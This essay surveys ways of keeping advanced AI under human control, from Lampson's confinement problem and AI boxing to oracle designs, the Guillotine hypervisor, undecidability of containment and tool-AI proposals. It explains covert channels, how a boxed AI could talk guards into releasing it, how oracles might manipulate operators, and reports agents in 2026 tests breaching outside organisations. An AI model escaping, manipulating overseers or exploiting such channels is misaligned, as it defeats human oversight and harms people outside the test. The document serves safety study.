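# Isolation, restricted access and ownership as ways of keeping advanced AI under human control

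## What the barriers are, and whose behaviour each one limits

Many proposals for keeping advanced artificial intelligence under human control rely more on a barrier around the system than on its good behaviour. They include running a powerful system on a machine with no outside connection, locking up the file that contains it, letting customers use it only through a company's servers, giving it to a few approved users first, and placing it with an owner who has special duties. These proposals come from different decades and address different worries. Philosophers writing about machines far more intelligent than people mostly wanted to stop the machine from escaping, while the companies and governments that handle today's systems have mostly tried to limit people's access to them.

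### The model and its weights

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody writes out the rules for how a current model does this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the research by an international group of experts, gives the usual description of the program as layers of simple processing nodes, with a strength for each connection between nodes. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths, called the model's weights, whenever the program gets an example wrong.

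Large language models, the type behind chatbots, usually have billions of weights or more, according to Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*. Such a model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is then a product of such steps:

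P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The weights determine every factor in that product, so anyone who can change them can change how the model tends to answer questions, including dangerous ones.

A model's weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored in a file that is easy to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with a first training stage that lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

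A model is also only part of the product people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, are part of the surrounding system, so someone who has only the model file does not have them. Others, such as training that makes the model refuse such requests, are in the weights, where further training can undo them.

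So it matters a great deal whether someone only uses a model or has a copy of it. With hosted access, the model stays on its owner's servers and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Some owners also let customers adapt a model through the API without giving them a copy. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Most of these models are only "open-weight", because the developer withholds the training data and code, though people often call them "open source".

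*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer hosting a model can decide who gets access, monitor use, and roll back a release. The developer loses these controls once it publishes the model's weights. It can choose to publish a closed model later, but nobody can reverse that decision afterwards. Sites that host model files can take a copy down, which stops many casual users but not a determined person who has already saved it elsewhere.

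Three looser labels overlap with these terms. An "access firewall" can mean any barrier that controls what passes between an AI system and the world, or between people and the system, so it may refer to isolation, hosted access or security around the weights, which serve different purposes. A "restricted black-box layer" most naturally means hosted access in which the user sends inputs and sees outputs but cannot see the weights. Engineers also use "black box" in a separate sense, for a component whose inner workings nobody understands. An "ownership regime" is the legal and organisational arrangement that determines who controls a model, its weights and its profits. Lawyers would call this corporate governance or public ownership.

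### Keeping the system in and keeping people out

Isolation, also known as boxing, confinement or sandboxing, limits what the AI system itself can do. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in which a boxed system can affect the outside world "only through some restricted preapproved channel". An extreme version is a machine that only answers questions. Hosted access, restricted release and locks on the weights instead limit which people can reach the system, and how.

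Either barrier can work while the other is missing. A company may run an AI agent, a system that pursues goals with tools such as a web browser, on servers that give customers no access to the weights, yet the agent itself can send messages and make purchases. Conversely, a model may run on a computer with no network connection while its operator types out its answers and sells them to anybody who asks. Publishing a model's weights does not connect it to anything, since a downloader may run it on an isolated laptop, but the original developer no longer decides whether it is isolated.

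The barriers constrain different parties. Isolation constrains the AI system, while hosted access and release rules constrain its users. Security around the model's weights constrains thieves and disloyal staff, and ownership rules constrain the owner, at least formally. Describing a model as "behind a firewall" does not specify which of these parties the firewall is meant to stop.

### What a system can do and what it aims at

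Much of the later literature uses a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He begins with two problems of delegation, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* sets out. The first, as old as employment, is how a project's sponsor can get its employees to carry out the sponsor's wishes. The second, which is new, is how the developer can get the AI to carry out the developer's wishes.

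Bostrom considers two classes of remedy for the new problem: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Motivation selection corresponds roughly to what researchers now call alignment, which means making a system tend to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects differing definitions of these terms. In one, alignment is an aspect of control, while in others "the control problem" means the whole difficulty of getting a superintelligent agent to serve its makers.

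Bostrom lists three methods of capability control besides boxing. Incentive methods place the system in surroundings where cooperating serves its own goals. Stunting limits its abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that lead to a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. Each method has drawbacks. A boxed system is useless unless the box lets something through. A system stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a strong system may work out a lot even from very little information.

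Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), distinguishes controlling a system's options from controlling its incentives; this list does not separate the two. Controlling options makes some acts impossible even if the system tries them. Without internet access, for example, it cannot do certain kinds of hacking. Controlling incentives leaves the act possible but gives the system a reason not to do it, such as the expectation that humans will catch it. This second approach depends on the system's goals. Both require security, monitoring and enforcement to improve as the system becomes more capable, which is where doubts about barriers usually start.

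Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement. *Superintelligence 20*, a later instalment of the same reading group, calls it "a short-term measure" and says that people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, makes the stronger claim that motivation selection is the only method with any chance of averting a takeover. One reason for this view is that a sufficiently capable system may find a way through or around its restraints. Another is that even a perfect box would not stop someone less careful from building an unconstrained system and overtaking the constrained one. This is possible because, as the notes in *Superintelligence 13* point out, boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a superintelligence and do not show how to use it safely to the full.

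This may be too pessimistic, according to the same notes. A constrained AI might be almost as useful as one that shares its makers' goals, or it might help them reach a more stable situation. If so, the extra time a barrier provides is quite valuable.

Other critics doubt that control is so hard. Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought it paid too little attention to cutting the machine's power, if necessary at the power station. That objection has some force for a machine at a single site, but much less for a model when thousands of strangers have copies.

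*Position* (2026), a more recent paper on why AI safety needs "effective controllability", gives control a permanent place. It grants that stronger alignment is valuable but denies that it makes control redundant. It argues that alignment shapes how a system behaves by default, while controllability concerns whether the system stays subject to explicit authority when that default is unsafe, insufficient or contested. People can disagree about what a system should do even when it works exactly as its developer intended, and aligning it with one party's intentions does not settle the disagreement. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

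In the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*, a political scientist made the related complaint that too many contributors say "we" when they discuss controlling AI. Politics always includes a "them", the commenter wrote, and some of those others will be less careful.

### Four threats

Access rules most obviously address misuse by outsiders, who use the model as a tool to do harm, for example to help with a cyberattack. A company that hosts the model can filter requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, although attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. An outsider who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Tse and colleagues add that the retrained model can then circulate, so many unskilled people can use one skilled person's work. But they also note that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify,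 which concentrates this danger among well-resourced actors.

Analysts call the risk a release adds, beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible, its marginal risk. This is hard to estimate, and a series of small increases can add up to a large one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That seems right, but it also means that much of the case for caution rests on what models could do rather than on a record of harm.

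Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could use the model without its owner's approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares such a theft to an open release, but potentially without any of the mitigations, and the thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that a legitimate developer faces. The report describes no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. That offers little reassurance, because it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

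A developer can copy some of a model's ability without breaking in to steal the model. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Securing the model file doesn't prevent this, because distillation uses the outputs, which the owner sells.

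Loss of control is a different kind of danger, since the harm comes from the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), stresses that a system would need both to have the ability to undermine control and to use it. Most discussions trace such behaviour to misalignment, but a person could also let a system loose on purpose. Some AI researchers have said that humanity should cede control to superior machines, though there is little evidence about how many people would act on that view.

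Barriers against people may not help with this threat at all. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, so they have an interest in the answer. Their reasoning is fair given the evidence, but anyone can run a published model without isolation, which would matter if the model were capable enough.

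Abuse by the owner gets the least attention in the technical literature. Bostrom does raise it, noting, according to *Superintelligence 15*, that a question-answering machine might be misused even if it works as intended. Isolation does not prevent this, because the owner uses the permitted channel. Alignment does not prevent it either if the system is aligned with the owner. Barriers that keep outsiders away may make the problem worse by leaving a valuable ability in fewer hands. Tse and colleagues therefore count the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, which let people outside a small set of firms and countries study, adapt and govern the technology. Publishing the weights weakens protection against misuse by outsiders, but it can also reduce the owner's advantage.

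Each of the main barriers is meant to address only some of these four threats. "Partly" means that the benefit is a side effect or depends on how people run the scheme.

| Measure | Misuse by outsiders | Theft of weights | Loss of control | Abuse by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the system | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Guarding the weights | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Hosted access | Yes | No | Partly | No |
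| Staged release | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Restricted release | Yes | No | No | Only if someone else picks the users |
| Company or public ownership rules | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Publishing the weights (no barrier) | No | Nothing left to steal | No | Partly |

A "yes" means that a barrier is meant to address the threat, whether or not it succeeds. Hosted access is marked "partly" under loss of control because the owner can withdraw a model that misbehaves, but only if the owner notices in time and the system is still running where the owner can stop it. Ownership rules can affect this threat only indirectly, through the decisions of the people in charge.

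Two questions apply to each of these measures. The first is what the barrier prevents if it holds, since even an unbreakable barrier may block the wrong thing. The second is who controls access to the system. This includes the person or body that decides who may use it and on what terms, and anyone who can overrule that decision or remove the decision-maker's control.

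## The sealed computer: isolating a system from the outside world

Computer scientists were trying to seal programs off decades before powerful AI existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might do its job correctly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence for a complaint. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

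Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the owner can read later. Others, which he called covert channels, use something that wasn't meant for communication. For instance, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can observe the changes. Even the bill for the service can carry a message. He thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), but that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures.

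Lampson's simplest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call on any other program. This would stop the leaks, but he called it "quite impractical" because it would also rule out routine requests to the operating system, which can carry a signal. His more workable rules let the program call on others that the customer either trusts or also confines, and require the customer to decide in advance what goes into every remaining channel. Enforcing this may mean deliberately slowing the program down. A customer who finds the slowdown too great can tolerate some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson saw no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

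### From confinement to the AI box

Lampson wanted to protect data from a program's owner. In the AI version, the danger is the program itself, and its output matters because of what it might lead people to do. Yampolskiy (2011) defined this AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for it in *Leakproofing the singularity*. He took up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to make the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, leakproof.

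The leakproof ideal is to develop advanced systems inside a simulated world, watch how they behave, and give them access to the real world only if they turn out to be benign. A perfectly leakproof simulation is impossible if people watch it, because watching brings information out. The people watching can also let the system out, and a system that understands human psychology could give them reasons to do so. Designers therefore need to restrict the information that goes in as well as what comes out. Confinement is more promising for early, weaker systems than for a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy claimed only that improving it "might delay" the harm.

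Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, report Bostrom's view that even a minimal communication channel cannot fully guarantee safety. Informal role-playing games, begun by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, provide a little evidence on whether people would keep an AI confined. One person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the AI players' success rate as surprisingly high. Games between volunteers are weak evidence about how trained staff with colleagues to consult would behave, but they don't support relying on willpower.

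### Building the box

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) brought the subject closer to ordinary computer security. It recommends containing unfinished systems while they are tested, because developers are very unlikely to get a safe design right on the first try. It does not propose containment as a long-term solution.

The most familiar layer is an air gap, keeping the computer off any outside network. Babcock and colleagues consider this possible in a laboratory but insufficient. An air gap does not stop a system from tampering with the hardware, the monitoring software or the tests themselves, and researchers who trust a falsified test may release the system voluntarily. Because advanced AI needs many processors, the sealed computer would probably be a cluster of machines in a data centre, linked to each other but not to the internet.

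Another layer controls information. The operator limits the system's answers and withholds material that could help it get around its restraints, such as personal details about staff or equipment manuals. Babcock and colleagues point out that researchers control everything the system learns, so secrecy may be more useful here than security experts usually consider it. However, a system can learn what people value only from information about people, which would also help it manipulate them. For current language models, much of this layer is already gone because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing.

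Software then has to confine the program and monitor it. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major isolation product they checked had had critical flaws within the previous two years. They therefore recommend combining different kinds of barriers, so that one flaw does not compromise the whole system, and adding tripwires that shut the system down. A tripwire might check for signs that the system has modified itself or is planning to deceive its developers. A tripwire for deception is much harder to build, because it requires detailed knowledge of how the system thinks. Either kind can produce false alarms, and staff may then ignore it or turn it off.

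All of this costs money and time, so Babcock and colleagues distinguish three grades of containment:

| Grade | Examples | Who would accept the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Network firewalls, virtual machines | Researchers who do not expect a human-level system |
| Medium | Specialised hardware, constant outside supervision | Responsible researchers who think they may have one |
| Heavy | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order, a very inaccessible data centre | Probably nobody in a competitive race |

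They expect only heavy containment to be suitable for a superintelligence, but competition makes it the least likely grade to be used.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is a detailed design for a box of this kind, down to the processor. It builds on the hypervisor, a program that runs other programs in virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware. An ordinary hypervisor shares processors with the programs it supervises, which creates covert channels like those that worried Lampson. In Guillotine, the model runs on its own processor cores with its own memory, and it has no physical route to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can pause the model, inspect or change its memory, and cut its power. It also prevents the model from creating new code as it runs, to stop it from making itself more capable.

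The model must use controlled channels, called ports, to reach anything else, including the graphics chips that do most of its calculations. It leaves a request in a shared area of memory, and the supervisor decides whether to carry it out and can log everything that passes. When the supervisor contacts another computer, it presents a certificate warning that the connection involves a potentially dangerous AI. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that models cannot work together to improve themselves. Mickens and colleagues want to keep the supervisor simple and to prove mathematically that it is free of certain bugs.

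If the software fails, there are physical switches. The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | Effect on the model | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It works normally through its ports | None needed |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more | Administrators relax the limits |
| Severed | It loses every port but keeps its power, so staff can examine it | Administrators restore the ports |
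| Offline | It loses power, and switches disconnect the cables | Staff reconnect it |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches also damage the cables | Staff replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the installation | None |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Five must agree to loosen it, but only three to tighten it. The supervisor can tighten it without them but can never loosen it. An AI trying to persuade people to let it out would therefore have to win over five administrators. It would also need five to prevent a shutdown, because if it won over only four, the other three could still shut it down. If the supervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

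These rules are well thought out, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem. Mickens and colleagues leave most of that job to a "misbehavior detector", which they treat as a replaceable component and only sketch. At the standard level people can still read the model's answers, and separate processors do not protect them from an answer that is persuasive and wrong. The design is also meant for a model that has finished training, so it does not address anything that goes wrong earlier. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion is speculative, because the machines they have in mind did not exist when they wrote.

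### Systems that only answer questions

Researchers call a perfectly isolated AI that can only answer questions an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found considerable difficulties in controlling even such a limited system. The basic difficulty, according to Armstrong and O'Rourke, is that the AI can still affect the world through its answers.

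An operator can respond by making the answers very short. Twenty yes/no answers carry at most 20 bits, which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. A written reply of 6,000 characters carries about 6,000 bits, or 300 times as much, on the rough assumption of one bit per character. English text carries so little information per character because readers can often guess what comes next. The written reply has room for a detailed argument or a tempting offer, which 20 bits cannot hold. A narrower channel therefore reduces the system's influence, but it also reduces its usefulness, since 20 bits cannot hold the design of a vaccine either.

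The 20-bit limit assumes that the operator learns only the answers. If the machine could choose among eight noticeably different delays before each answer, every answer would carry three extra bits, and the total would rise to 80. Lampson's remedy of releasing the answers on a fixed schedule still works here.

In the design Armstrong and O'Rourke call a low-bandwidth oracle, the operator gives the system a list of permitted answers, all short enough to be safe. They warn that answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose people are confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operator might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest, but the halves may combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting the answer safe only if the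 operator can check and reward the first half before asking for the other. For the same reason, each oracle should maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might spread a plan over many answers.

The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure what is at stake. An engineer who asks whether a damaged dam will hold gets a one-bit answer, and a false "yes" could drown a town. Armstrong and O'Rourke are especially wary of questions where the answer can help make itself true, such as which share price will rise, since investors may buy whichever share the oracle names.

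Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, tries to remove the reason to manipulate anyone. The operator asks for a number, such as a share price in three months' time. On rare, random occasions nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On every other occasion the oracle gets no reward, and the operator shuts it down before reading what it wrote. Its reward is

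R = I · S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer and F is the true value. I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that pays best on average for an honest estimate. Since the oracle earns nothing when it has a reader, it gains nothing by manipulating one. Its best policy is to report the value it would expect if nobody saw the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the error fell to zero. When the public saw them, they influenced investors and customers, and the error never disappeared. A company that would have made a profit of 6, for example, made 7.8. The experiment illustrates what the oracle is predicting, but it doesn't test safety, because a network this simple could not manipulate anybody.

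The counterfactual design also needs questions whose answers a machine can check reliably. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment on the occasions when nobody reads the answer. The design also assumes that the system pursues the reward its designers wrote down, but part of the worry about misaligned AI is that it might not.

### Is containment mathematically impossible?

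Alfonseca and colleagues claim that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, however good the engineering. Their argument rests on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program and input.

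By containment, Alfonseca and colleagues mean a control that stops the machine whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a control needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether program R will harm humans when it receives input D. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. Suppose that this procedure exists and is always right. Now take any program T with any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

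1. It runs T on I.
2. If T finishes, it runs a routine that harms humans.

Running T is harmless, because in this argument T has no contact with the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful if T halts and harmless otherwise, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T halts. Because T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and conclude that containment is incomputable.

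The same method works for much more than harm. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, rules out a general test for any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

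The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* rules out a single procedure that judges every possible program correctly, but it does not show that any particular system is impossible to contain. Yampolskiy believes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, yet he grants in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program from its source code. Melo and colleagues argue that developers could build provably aligned systems out of operations already proved to be aligned, and that the design should guarantee that the system always stops. This would avoid having to judge an arbitrary model after it is built, though companies train models very differently today.

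The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the control must allow everything harmless. A cautious operator can refuse whatever looks doubtful and accept losing some useful results. Time limits also help, because if the operator cuts the power after an hour, it no longer matters whether the program would eventually have stopped. Neither measure makes a system safe, since a program can do harm within the hour, but the theorem does not rule them out.

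Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that proofs of correctness are available only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, while a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty needs powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable argument about what makes a system useful, but it is not a mathematical proof. They also concede that people use billions of unproven programs every day without disaster, and that computability theory cannot be used to determine whether a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense.

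This result is a good reason to distrust any supposedly infallible automatic checker, even if it is an AI. That includes the detector in Guillotine.

### When real test environments failed

Engineers care more about how well isolation works for the systems they have. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) rates the arguments a developer could use to show that a system is safe. It rates isolation as strong in practicality and in maximum strength, meaning how convincing the argument can be at its best, but weak in scalability, because isolation becomes less reliable as systems become more capable.

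By 2026 the weakness had led to real breaches. Agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in July.

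Anthropic said the tests had been misconfigured. This is a more mundane failure than most of the theory envisages, since the planned barrier was never properly put in place. Detection was also slow. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Both companies later paused some of their training.

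A mistake in the setup was enough to cause all of this, even without a superintelligence, because nobody was watching closely enough to catch it in time. Better processors would not fix either problem unless someone also checked, before and during each test, that the system was as isolated as its operators believed.

### Who gains from a working box

A box that works gives great power to whoever runs it. The operator chooses the questions, sees the answers first and decides whether to share them. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate their low-bandwidth oracle by asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. If the oracle chooses among 500 companies, each answer carries fewer than nine bits of information. That is too little to talk anyone into opening the box, but a reliable answer every week could make the operator extremely rich. A government could ask where a rival's defences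 are weakest.

Mickens and colleagues would share some of this power more widely. They want the law to require dangerous models to run on Guillotine or a similar system, with in-person inspections modeled on those in nuclear arms treaties, and they would reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. A regulator would issue the certificates. However, these checks are mainly meant to contain the model, and they put few limits on what its operator may ask it to do. The vote among seven administrators checks the owner only if the owner does not appoint all seven.

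## Limited opaque parts inside a checkable system: the "tool AI" proposals

Guillotine and similar designs put a barrier around a whole AI system, while other proposals put barriers inside it. Designers would split a job among several AI models, keep each model narrow or weak, and join the models with ordinary software that people can read and test. The models could remain black boxes, because nobody would need to understand how they work inside. Safety would depend on what each model receives, what it may pass on and who checks the result.

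### What makes an AI a tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen traces the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who apparently introduced it in 2011. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both work out which action would score best on some measure. The tool then shows the user its result, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it displays a route but doesn't drive the car.

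Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses the term more broadly. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He judges systems by three properties:

| Property | Strong if the system | Strong example | Weak example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carries out long tasks or consequential actions without much oversight | Self-driving cars | GPT-4 |
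| Generality | Handles many kinds of task, including ones nobody trained it for | GPT-4 | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at what it does best | AlphaFold | GPT-4 |

Full artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. Aguirre wants governments to prevent it, at least until someone can guarantee that it is safe. A tool lacks at least one of the properties, or has them only to a degree that people can control. It may still be dangerous, but he thinks people can manage a dangerous tool, such as a chainsaw, better than a pet tiger.

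Builders could also assemble a broad, powerful tool from parts. Some parts could be black boxes, but none should come close to AGI, and only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. Aguirre limits each part because he considers full AGI inherently uncontrollable. If one part reached that level, the software around it would only be a form of containment, with the same weaknesses as other forms. He also wants the parts to communicate in a form people can follow, even if a private code would be more efficient.

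He calls such a system "strictly controllable" if people stay closely involved and make the important decisions, and if its developer guarantees limits on what it can do wherever it acts by itself. A guarantee here means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A clean record in testing would not be enough without an argument that connects the tests to real use.

The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for the software around a model and perhaps for the model itself. The halting problem does not rule out such proofs for a program designed to allow them. But nobody has such a proof for a large language model, and he expects fully verified AI to need quite different designs.

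### Services in place of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (K. Eric Drexler, 2019) had already described how a whole industry might work this way, under the name Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One service develops new ones, so the collection can grow to cover any task without any single system doing everything.

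Unlike Aguirre, Drexler allows services to become superintelligent, and he relies on keeping their tasks bounded. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but its job still ends when it delivers the translation. He also expects competition to keep components focused, since a component that spends effort on anything else runs more slowly and costs more. This is a good argument against wasteful behavior, but a weaker one against bad behavior that uses few resources or improves the component's test scores.

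Drexler recommends controlling opaque components at their boundaries. Developers can decide what information a component receives, whether it keeps any memory between tasks and which other services it may call. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever code it uses internally. Its requests to other services also give some idea of what it is doing. A system that organises food production would have good reason to call a delivery service, but a request for help making nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

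These controls are easier to apply to a model trained on a small, selected dataset than to a current language model. Developers train language models on so much text that they often cannot say what a model does not know.

### A drug-design system, part by part

Drexler sketches a general process for engineering design, with separate steps for stating a goal, generating candidates and testing them. Here is how it might work for a team that wants a new antibiotic:

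| Part | What it sees | What it may do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: a language model | The scientists' request | Draft a specification | Start a search before the scientists approve the draft |
| Search: an opaque model | The specification and a library of molecules | Propose new molecules in a fixed format | Use the internet or contact the laboratory |
| Prediction: an opaque model | One molecule at a time | Estimate its effectiveness and toxicity | Remember earlier molecules |
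| Checking: ordinary software and a second predictor | Molecules and estimates | Reject a molecule or pass it on, and record why | Change its own limits |
| Approval: people | A short list with benefits, costs and risks | Choose what to make, or choose nothing | See risks that every earlier part missed |
| Ordering: ordinary software | The signed approval | Send the order to the laboratory | Order anything without a signature |

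Suppose the scientists ask for a molecule that blocks a protein some bacteria need and doesn't harm the liver. The interface turns this into measurable requirements, and the scientists correct them. The search model proposes 100,000 molecules. The predictor scores each one, the checking software removes those that break a rule or score badly, and the scientists choose a few of the rest. Laboratory tests and clinical trials come next, and the developers use the results to improve the predictor.

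If the search model acquired a goal of its own, it could pursue that goal only by proposing molecules. It could not write a persuasive letter to the staff, buy computing time or order a chemical. The engineers could inspect every message between the parts, and they might be able to prove that the ordering software never sends an unsigned order. Somebody would still have to test each approved molecule, because the engineers could not prove that it is harmless.

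### Do agents beat tools?

Gwern argues that systems like this will lose to agents, partly because human approval is slow. If people account for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast machines can only double its speed. In general, if people account for a share h of the time, the speed-up is at most 1/h.

How much this matters depends on the work. If approval in the antibiotic project takes 3 days out of 300, and tests take up most of the rest, removing the human step would save only 1% of the time. But if better machines cut everything else to 3 days, approval would take up half the total time, and the company would have a much stronger reason to drop it. High-frequency trading firms have that reason from the start.

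People can also make the results worse. For some years, chess players who chose among a computer's suggested moves did better than the computer alone. Gwern reports that by around 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, were increasingly deciding such games.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think can learn more efficiently than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting does not help. The argument is also about performance rather than safety, since an agent that can refrain from a dangerous action can still take it.

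A planning tool may recommend that it be allowed to act on its own plans. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best use of its owner's resources will count itself among those resources. For example, the best plan for finding an antibiotic might be to let the tool run the laboratory.

Drexler addresses one part of this worry, that an adviser might manipulate people into accepting its plan. Let V be the value of a plan if people follow it, and p the probability that they do. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, an adviser trained to get results will maximise p × V. Suppose plan A is worth 10 but has a 30% chance of acceptance, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. This adviser recommends B, because 5.4 is more than 3, and it gains from any trick that raises p. An adviser trained to maximise V alone recommends A and has nothing to gain from persuasion.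 It may still recommend handing over the laboratory if that is the most effective plan, but the owner can refuse.

Drexler also doubts that the market needs a single all-purpose agent, because customers pay for results, and a collection of services can deliver the same results with parts that engineers can test and replace. People may have to hand over tactical decisions that must be made quickly, such as launching a defensive missile, but strategic decisions usually leave time for a person to choose among good options. He concedes that somebody will probably build AGI agents anyway unless others actively prevent it, and that competition may reward advice that is appealing but harmful.

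Aguirre relies less on the market and would use the law to change its incentives. Anyone who builds or runs a system strong in all three properties would be liable for the harm it does, even without negligence. Ordinary liability rules would apply if the developer showed that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre would also impose hard limits on computing power, at first 10²⁷ calculations for training and 10²⁰ per second for operation. These limits would also make modular systems more competitive, because nobody could overtake them simply by training a much larger model.

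Developments so far support Gwern's prediction about what companies would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes the push for agents to customer demand and adds that training models to be effective also makes them behave more like agents. Customer demand alone does not show that agents earn their owners more than tools would.

### Safe parts and trustworthy checks

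A system can behave badly even if every part works as intended. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps, which can find each driver a good route and still make traffic worse when thousands of drivers follow their directions. In the antibiotic project, a search model that learns from the predictor's scores may drift towards molecules that the predictor wrongly scores as safe. No part is designed to do this, and testing each part separately could miss it.

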